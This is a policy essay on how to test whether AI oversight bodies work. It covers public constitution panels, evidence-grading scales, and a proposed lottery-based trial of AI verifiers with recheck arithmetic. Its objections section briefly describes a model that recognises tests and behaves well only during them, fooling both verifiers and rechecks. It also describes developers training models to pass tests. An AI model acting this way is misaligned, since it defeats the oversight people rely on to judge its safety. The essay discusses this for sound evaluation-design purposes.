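Auditors and regulators can check whether a company follows a rule, but someone has to decide what the rule should be, and several AI companies have asked members of the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited about 1,000 American adults to help draft a constitution, the list of principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. They chose a group that resembled the adult population in age, sex, income and region. Participants wrote 1,127 statements online and cast 38,252 votes on them.

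*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on Anthropic's own. The public version showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability, and did as well on language and mathematics. This is one of the few comparisons in the field that isolates the effect of a mechanism. However, it used a research model, and some of the researchers worked for Anthropic. The researchers also had to merge and reword the public's statements, so the public did not write the final text alone.

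One decision can be traced to the exercise. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights from this research. This is a small change for a process with more than a thousand statements.

In 2025 OpenAI also surveyed more than 1,000 people in different countries about how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its written rules for the models, chose which disagreements to act on, and changed some of the rules.

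In deliberation, unlike voting on statements, people hear arguments and discuss them before deciding. Meta came closer to this in October 2023, when it worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, 1,545 people discussed AI chatbots in small online groups, questioned experts, and answered surveys before and after. Such surveys can measure whether discussion changed participants' minds. It is much harder to identify a decision that Meta made differently as a result.

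The most convincing link between a panel and a decision involves Taiwan's government. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 volunteers who reflected the population to discuss how to deal with online scams and faked advertisements. In July the legislature passed a law that makes large platforms verify who is paying for advertisements, an idea participants had supported. The timing is consistent with the panel having influenced the law, but the ministry might have proposed the same measure anyway. A dated record of the ministry's plans before the panel met would have settled much of the doubt.

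Random invitations do not remove selection bias, because people can decline. If 30% of the population is keenly interested in AI and five times as likely as everyone else to accept, keen people will make up about 68% of those who accept. Organisers can balance volunteers by age, sex and region, but they also need to ask about interest in AI and balance for it, or the panel will match the public's demographics but not its views.

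Companies also control the question. A panel that may only comment on the tone of a chatbot cannot tell a developer to delay a model, however well the organisers choose its members. The exercises described here dealt with how AI should behave or what rules should cover it, and the company or government kept the final decision. Their record on the four questions is set beside that of the other mechanisms here:

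| Mechanism | Carried out? | Behaviour changed? | Harm reduced? | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audits under Local Law 144 | Poorly: 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit in the first check, and the state found enforcement ineffective | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Independent audits of frontier developers | Mostly proposals; the two highest assurance levels are not yet feasible | No evidence yet | No evidence yet | No evidence yet |
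| Outside reviews of risk reports | Yes, at a few companies that agreed to them | Some evidence: preparing for METR led Anthropic to find a missed incident | Not measured | Not measured |
| Published safety frameworks | Developers publish them, but outsiders can rarely check whether they follow them | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Incident reports under SB 53 | Duty in force since January 2026; first state summary due from 2027 | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
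| Public panels and surveys | Yes, by several companies and governments | A few traceable changes, most of them small | Less bias in one research model | Not measured |

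## A standard for trialling AI oversight bodies

Governments know little about the effects of AI audits, incident reports and public panels, largely because nobody decided beforehand what to measure. Researchers in economics, social investment and medicine have developed scales for judging whether evidence is good enough to act on. Parts of these scales would suit new AI oversight bodies, but each scale omits something that matters for an institution.

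### Existing evidence scales

The Maryland scale runs from 1 to 5 and measures how well a study separates a programme's effect from other influences. *The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale (SMS)* sets out the version that What Works Growth, a British research centre, uses to review economic policies. A simple before-and-after comparison scores 1, or 2 if the researchers adjust for other changes. A study that follows a similar comparison group over the same period scores 3. One that relies on an event that assigned the programme almost at random scores 4, and a randomised trial scores 5. The centre shortlists only evaluations that could score at least 3.

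The Gujarat audit trial would probably score 5, and the comparison of early and late entrants to the FCA's sandbox about 3. Connecticut's law does not require a comparison group for its pilot of verifiers, so the evaluation may score only 1 or 2. Under What Works Growth's *Quick-scoring guide for the Maryland Scientific Method Scale*, a randomised trial drops to 4 if it has one serious problem, such as a comparison group that also gets much of the treatment, and to 3 if it has two.

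The levels do not mention sample size, so a trial with three AI developers in each group could score 5 and still be able to detect only a very large effect. Evidence from inside a single company, such as an engineer's message cancelling a release because of a verifier's finding, does not count on this scale. With so few developers, it might be the best evidence available.

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, wanted to invest in new products that had no record yet. Puttick and Ludlow's *Standards of Evidence for Impact Investing* (2012) set out five levels for a company to move through as its product developed. At level 1, the company only has to explain why the product should help. Level 2 requires data showing improvement among users, and level 3 requires a comparison group. Level 4 requires an independent evaluation or, in a shorter version from Nesta, at least one independent replication.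 At level 5, someone else can run the product elsewhere and still get the benefit. Nesta planned to invest more as companies moved up.

One of the fictional examples is a website that teaches children to read using synthetic phonics. Randomised trials support the teaching method, but the website starts at level 1 because nobody has tested this use of the method. By the same reasoning, an AI verification scheme that copies Gujarat's reform would start at level 1, however good the Gujarat trial was.

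Nesta's levels suit products that customers can stop buying. An oversight body may keep its legal powers even if it never gets past level 1, and its mistakes can hurt people who never chose to rely on it.

Medical guideline writers use a system called GRADE to rate how certain a body of evidence is, from high to very low. According to *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), randomised trials start at high and other studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias, and can raise it if a well-conducted non-randomised study finds a very large effect. Studies with no comparison group almost always end up at very low. Guyatt and colleagues also advise reviewers to be suspicious of evidence that consists of small, industry-funded studies. Most of the evidence on outside reviews of AI developers would probably rate very low.

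They allow an exception that is useful for AI pilots. Some harms can happen only to people who receive the treatment, and for these a study without a comparison group can give high-certainty evidence. For example, a study of serious complications in more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000. Hardly anyone gets a perforated bowel by chance in a given month, so the researchers didn't need a comparison group. Similarly, a verifier can leak a company's secrets only if the company has let it in. Connecticut's pilot could therefore produce good evidence about leaks and fees even if it produced almost none about benefits.

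GRADE is harder to use for rules that affect whole populations. Hilton Boon, Thomson and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in applying the GRADE approach in public health guidelines*, describe a review of cash payments to poor households in which some studies reported dozens of similar outcomes, such as the numbers of goats, cows and chickens. The reviewers struggled to choose which to report. In another case, guideline writers found it hard to reconcile trial results with models in which mosquito control with poor coverage could protect a few people at the expense of their neighbours. Verification might likewise push risky uses towards unverified models, and a study of only verified models would not detect this.

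None of the three scales specifies how much evidence a government should have before it permanently establishes a body in law or lets a body's approval count against an injured person in court.

### Matching the evidence to the step

The standard in the next table is a proposal that no government has tried. It takes the idea of requiring more evidence at each stage from Nesta, the need for a comparison group from the Maryland scale, and the need for an independent repeat from both Nesta and the arithmetic of replication. The four steps, the limits on each and the numbers are new.

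| Step | Evidence to require first | Limits on the step |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | A written account of how the body should reduce harm, and a complete trial plan | Few cases, a fixed end date, and only decisions that the government can reverse |
| Temporary adoption | One trial with a comparison group, in which an independently measured outcome improved enough to matter | The law expires after about three years unless legislators renew it |
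| Permanent adoption | A second successful trial by a different team on new cases, with ordinary staff and some reluctant companies, and a record of the costs | Rechecks continue, and the agency publishes the results every year |
| Legal protection for companies that pass | All of the above, plus independent rechecks of 93 randomly chosen passes that find no more than one wrong | Protection covers only the version tested and ends if later rechecks go badly |

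A first trial of an oversight body requires a plausible argument that the body will work and a limit on the damage if that argument is wrong. It doesn't require evidence that the body works, because the trial is meant to produce that evidence.

Legal protection comes last because it makes injured people bear the cost of a verifier's mistakes. The 2025 drafts of SB 813 would have started with this step.

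Finding at most one error in 93 rechecked passes gives 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of passes are wrong. Finding none in 59 would give the same confidence, but good verifiers would fail that test more often. A scheme with 1% of its passes wrong would meet the 59-pass test 55% of the time and the 93-pass test 76% of the time. A scheme with 6% wrong would meet either test less than 3% of the time. Gujarat's reformed auditors still falsely reported about 6% of readings as compliant, so even that successful reform would not have justified a legal shield.

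As the adoption calculation showed, a government could skip the first trial of a measure such as incident reporting, where waiting would be harmful and failure would do little damage, and adopt it temporarily instead. The agency would have to measure its effects from the first day, because otherwise temporary adoption would amount to permanent adoption with a later deadline.

A permanent scheme should become temporary again, with an expiry date, if rechecks show that false passes have returned to their old level. Otherwise, a body that passed two trials in 2030 could still rely on those results in 2045.

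### What to settle before the trial starts

Evaluators have to make eight decisions before anyone sees a result. The right-hand column applies them to a trial of independent verification organisations (IVOs).

| Decision | In a trial of AI verifiers |
|---|---|
| The claim | Verifiers chosen by lot and paid from a common fund wrongly pass fewer tests than verifiers whom developers choose and pay |
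| The comparison | Tests on the same developers' models, divided between the two arrangements by lot |
| An outcome measured independently | The share of tests that the verifier passed and an independent recheck failed |
| An evaluator with no stake | A university team that did not design the scheme, does not sell audits and takes no money from developers |
| A published analysis plan | One main outcome, the exact calculation, and forecasts by officials, developers and verifiers |
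| A failure threshold | The result rules out a fall in false passes of 10 percentage points or more |
| An expiry date | Three years after the first test, unless legislators act |
| A plan for repetition | A second state has agreed to use the same measures and has set money aside |

The cash payment studies illustrate why the plan should name one main outcome. An evaluator who measured 20 outcomes of a scheme that had no effect would on average find one significant at the 5% level, and a supporter of the scheme would want to emphasize it.

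Forecasts take little effort to collect and make a result harder to dismiss afterwards. METR published lessons from a randomised trial of AI help in biology, run in summer 2025 with a research group called Active Site. Over eight weeks, 153 novices tried basic laboratory tasks, some with AI models and others with only the internet. AI seemed to help with individual steps, but it did not significantly raise the share of people who completed the three core tasks. Most experts had predicted otherwise, and because the researchers had recorded the predictions, everyone could see how far the result should change their minds.

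Without a failure threshold, the scheme's supporters can describe any disappointing result as promising. The threshold above uses the 95% interval rather than statistical significance, because a small trial may not find a significant effect even if the scheme works.

### Verifiers chosen by lot

California's SB 813 lets developers choose and pay their own verifiers. The trial would compare this arrangement with one based on the Gujarat reform, and would run as follows:

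1. Developers that take part agree to accept any approved verifier, and pay a fee fixed in advance into a common fund.
2. For each new model, the evaluator lists the planned tests and sorts them into similar pairs. A pair might be two tests of whether the model will help with a cyberattack. A lottery sends one test of each pair to the developer's own verifier and the other to a verifier drawn by lot and paid from the fund.
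3. The verifiers report a pass or a fail on each test, using the same written criteria.
4. A third organisation repeats one test in five, without saying which, within ten days of the report.
5. In the second year, the verifiers drawn by lot earn more if the rechecks agree with their reports.

The trial would recheck tests by developers' own verifiers, but the results would not affect those verifiers' pay. Because the trial plan would be published, the rechecks could not be covert, as they were in Gujarat. Verifiers who knew about them might take more care than usual, and the trial would then understate the benefit of the reform.

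The recheck has to use the same version of the model. Brundage and colleagues report that models have changed in the middle of outside evaluations, and that some providers switch to weaker versions without notice when their systems are busy. Developers would have to keep the tested version available until the rechecks end. If a recheck finds a dangerous fault that the verifier missed, the evaluator should tell the developer and the state at once, even though this will affect the rest of the trial.

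The trial can show whether verifiers report accurately, but not whether verification makes models safer, because a developer's fix applies to the whole model and improves results in both halves of the tests. Evaluators could record which faults developers fixed and look for evidence that a verifier's report was the reason, but they should not present that evidence as a result of the lottery.

Nothing in SB 813 appears to prevent such a trial. When the Government Operations Agency writes its criteria for designating IVOs, it could ask applicants to accept rechecks. The law also requires IVOs to retain for five years any material they redact from their annual reports, so an evaluator who negotiated access could compare the redacted and unredacted versions. Developers would have to volunteer for the trial.

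### How many rechecks the trial needs

A trial with too few rechecks would probably miss a real improvement. With two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is roughly

7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

where *a* is the share of false passes under the old arrangement and *b* the share under the new one. The 7.85 reflects the usual 5% cut-off for significance and a power of 80%.

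If AI verifiers were as unreliable as Gujarat's auditors and the reform worked as well as it did there, false passes would fall from 29% to 6%. The numerator of the formula would be 7.85 × (0.206 + 0.056), or about 2.06, and the denominator would be 0.23 squared, or 0.053, which gives 39 rechecks per group. If the reform worked only half as well, false passes would fall to 17.5% and the trial would need 208 rechecks per group. A trial with 39 per group would detect this smaller improvement less than a quarter of the time.

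These numbers hold only if every recheck is independent, but rechecks at the same company tend to have similar results, since the company may be unusually careful or its verifier unusually lenient. Evaluators measure this similarity with a within-firm correlation, which is 0 if results at the same company are no more alike than results at different companies, and 1 if all results at the same company are identical. With ten rechecks per company and a correlation of 0.3, the trial needs 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many rechecks.

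| False passes before and after | Rechecks per group if all are independent | Rechecks per group with ten per company | Companies per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% to 6% | 39 | 144 | 15 |
| 29% to 17.5% | 208 | 770 | 77 |
| 10% to 2% | 135 | 498 | 50 |

The last row is there because nobody knows how often AI verifiers wrongly pass a test. If they do so 10% of the time, even a reform that removes four fifths of the errors is hard to detect. Rechecking a few dozen existing audits before the trial would show which row is closest.

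Rechecking more tests at each company helps only up to a point, because the results would still depend on which companies happened to be in each group. A trial of the first row's effect would need at least 12 companies per group, however many tests were rechecked. There are fewer than 24 frontier developers, and some might not volunteer.

The lottery in the design above avoids this problem by dividing tests within each company. A careful company's tests then appear in both groups, so differences in care between companies cancel out. If eight developers each submitted six models a year, with eight tests per model, there would be 384 tests a year, or 192 in each group. Rechecking one in five would give about 38 per group, almost exactly the number needed for the large effect.

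Evaluators could also assign whole models at random, so that a single verifier handles all of a model's tests. This would prevent one verifier's strictness from influencing another working on the same model, and it would require less duplicated access. But tests on the same model tend to give similar results. With a correlation of 0.3 within models, the trial would need about 46 rechecks per group, which would take around 14 months. Either plan is feasible. Assigning whole models seems better where developers release models often, and assigning individual tests seems better where they don't.

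This arithmetic could be wrong because Connecticut will approve at most five verifiers. If one is much worse than the rest, the results will depend partly on which arrangement it happens to be assigned to. The evaluator can reduce this problem by having the same verifiers work under both arrangements, as some audit firms did in Gujarat, and comparing each verifier's work under the two.

Rechecks of AI models are also less certain than measurements of smoke. Suppose the rechecking organisation notices only 90% of false passes and wrongly disputes 5% of the other results. The measured rates would then be about 30% and 10%, not 29% and 6%, and the trial would need 62 rechecks per group. Before the trial, the organisation could recheck models with planted faults to measure how often it makes each kind of mistake.

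Another reason to want more than 39 rechecks is that such a small trial could easily succeed but could hardly ever reach the failure threshold of ruling out a 10-point fall. If the reform had no effect, the 95% interval around the result would extend about 20 points in either direction. With 208 rechecks per group, it would extend about 9 points, and one trial would have roughly an even chance or slightly better of exposing a useless scheme.

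One solution is to stop after the first 39 per group if the effect is already clear, and otherwise continue to 208. Evaluators must plan this in advance and use a stricter cut-off for the first look, because applying the usual 5% cut-off both times would make a useless scheme appear to have an effect about 9% of the time. Reaching 208 within about a year would mean rechecking nearly every test. Evaluators could tell verifiers that one test in five counts towards their pay, and recheck the others for research only.

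### Cost, staff and timing

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at the lowest of their four assurance levels would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the next level $1 million or more. Verifying 48 models a year at the lowest level would therefore cost about $14 million to $29 million. Developers who wanted their models verified would pay most of that even without a trial. If a recheck costs as much as the original test, rechecking one test in five would add perhaps $3 million to $6 million, and rechecking every test would roughly double the total cost.

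This is far more than Virginia's budget for studying verification, but it is in line with what AI safety research already costs. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for one leading set of biology test questions and an estimated $0.4 million for another. METR's post suggests that AI companies could pay through a pooled fund, or that government AI safety institutes could run the trials. Innovation Growth Lab's *A short introduction to policy experimentation* argues that trials cost no more than other kinds of evaluation, because the programme and the data collection are the expensive parts either way. The lab exists to promote policy experiments, but it is probably right here, since any honest evaluation of verifiers would need the rechecks.

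METR's post describes people as a bigger obstacle than money, especially people who are good at running operations. The biology trial took four people more than a year, although the laboratory work lasted only eight weeks. They spent much of the rest designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting participants. (The post's author worked on the trial and is keen for others to follow, and the post advertises Active Site's vacancies, but these details count against trials more than for them.)

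Connecticut has a similar timing problem, since its evaluation is due only 18 months after the pilot starts. If evaluators began preparing on the pilot's first day and took ten months, they would have about eight months of results. At the pace assumed above, that is about 25 rechecks per group, too few to detect even the large effect. If they prepared before July 2027, they would have 18 months of results and about 58 rechecks per group. Connecticut's university institute should therefore start preparing in early 2027 and recruit developers while the department is still choosing verifiers.

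### Objections to trialling AI oversight

Dividing tests within companies deals with the statistical part of the objection that there are too few developers. It also keeps the other companies' results valid if one leaves halfway through, because each company supplies its own comparison. In a trial that assigned whole companies, losing one large developer could make the two groups very different.

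Eight developers would still be a small and self-selected group. Brundage and colleagues describe outside assessment as voluntary and limited to a few developers, with some companies engaging much less than others. A trial gives no evidence about companies that refuse to join. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can, and a state could likewise publish the names of developers that declined. The state could also include smaller AI companies in the trial, although their models may be easier to verify than frontier ones.

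Catastrophes are still too rare for any trial to measure how often they happen, so anyone who considers them the only outcome worth measuring has to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether verifiers find planted faults.

**AI changes faster than trials can run.** Four new frontier models came out during the biology trial. METR's post notes that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so nobody can run a long trial for each one. It proposes thorough trials about twice a year, with quick tests of each new model in between. If governments needed evidence constantly, researchers could run a continuous trial, recruiting new participants as new models came out.

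The trial of verifiers can also run continuously, because each new model enters the lottery. The answer to its main question, whether verifiers try to please the clients that pay them, changes more slowly than the models do. Methods for finding faults can go out of date much sooner, so evaluators should report accuracy separately for each generation of models and repeat the accuracy tests most often.

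METR's proposal requires the release to be reversible to a meaningful degree. If a trial finds a problem with a model that runs only on the company's own computers, the company can tighten its safeguards, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. If a developer plans to publish a model in full, the rechecks should therefore be finished before release. If that is impossible, the state should not rely on the trial to protect anyone.

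**Companies and verifiers will adapt to being tested**, and the design has to allow for it. Suppose a verifier fakes three of the eight tests on a model. If the rechecking organisation picks one test in five at random, there is about a 49% chance that it repeats at least one of the fakes. If it uses the same list every time, the verifier will soon learn which tests it can safely fake, and the chance falls to zero. The organisation should choose tests at random and keep the choice secret until the verifier submits its report.

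Developers could adapt too, by training models to pass the tests. Partly to prevent this, Brundage and colleagues recommend secure testing environments where the developer cannot watch or influence the tests. For some questions, such as whether a company notices a customer misusing its model, the evaluator has to look like an ordinary customer because special access would spoil the test.

A harder problem is a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them. It might fool both the verifier and the rechecking organisation, which would then agree that it had passed, so false passes would look rare under both arrangements. Planted faults would reveal the problem only if they included this behaviour. Evaluators could compare test results with incidents after release, but a low rate of false passes should count for less as models get better at spotting tests.

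Participants may also behave well only while the trial lasts, so the rechecks should continue afterwards, at a lower rate if necessary. Verifiers would then never know that their work was going unchecked, and the published rechecks would show any relapse.

The most serious objection is that evidence standards give opponents an excuse for delay, since tobacco companies used demands for proof to delay regulation. This objection applies less to a standard that requires no proof before the first trial and lets governments adopt low-risk measures immediately. But an opponent could still underfund the trial, refuse to take part, or argue about the plan for years.

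Legislators can make delay less rewarding by deciding what happens if the trial does not take place. For example, a law could require all developers to use verifiers drawn by lot for three years if they have not joined the trial by a certain date. Companies that dislike compulsory verification would then have a reason to help with the trial. The legislature would have to accept an untested rule for three years, so it should use this approach only where a failed rule would do little harm. It should not attach legal protection to the rule.

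Governments can also prepare during the trial. METR's post advises AI companies to think in advance about which trial results would trigger safeguards, and to build those safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because they take months to develop. A legislature could likewise draft the permanent law while the trial runs and specify which result would bring the law into force. Little work would be wasted if the trial failed, whereas waiting for a success before drafting could delay the law by a year or more.

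People may also misread the ratings. "Very low certainty" means that researchers do not know whether something works, but it is easily quoted as if it meant that the thing does not work. *Use of the GRADE approach in health policymaking and evaluation* reports that NICE, which advises Britain's health services, said in 2013 that it did not use GRADE for complex public health measures mainly because most of the evidence was not from randomised trials. It has since adopted the system for them. Rehfuess and Akl (2013), in *Current experience with applying the GRADE approach to public health interventions*, found that groups using GRADE for such work welcomed its rigour and openness but had trouble grading the evidence. Evidence ratings for AI oversight bodies should come with a plain statement of what nobody has tested yet, and with a rating of existing arrangements on the same scale, which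 in most cases would also be very low.
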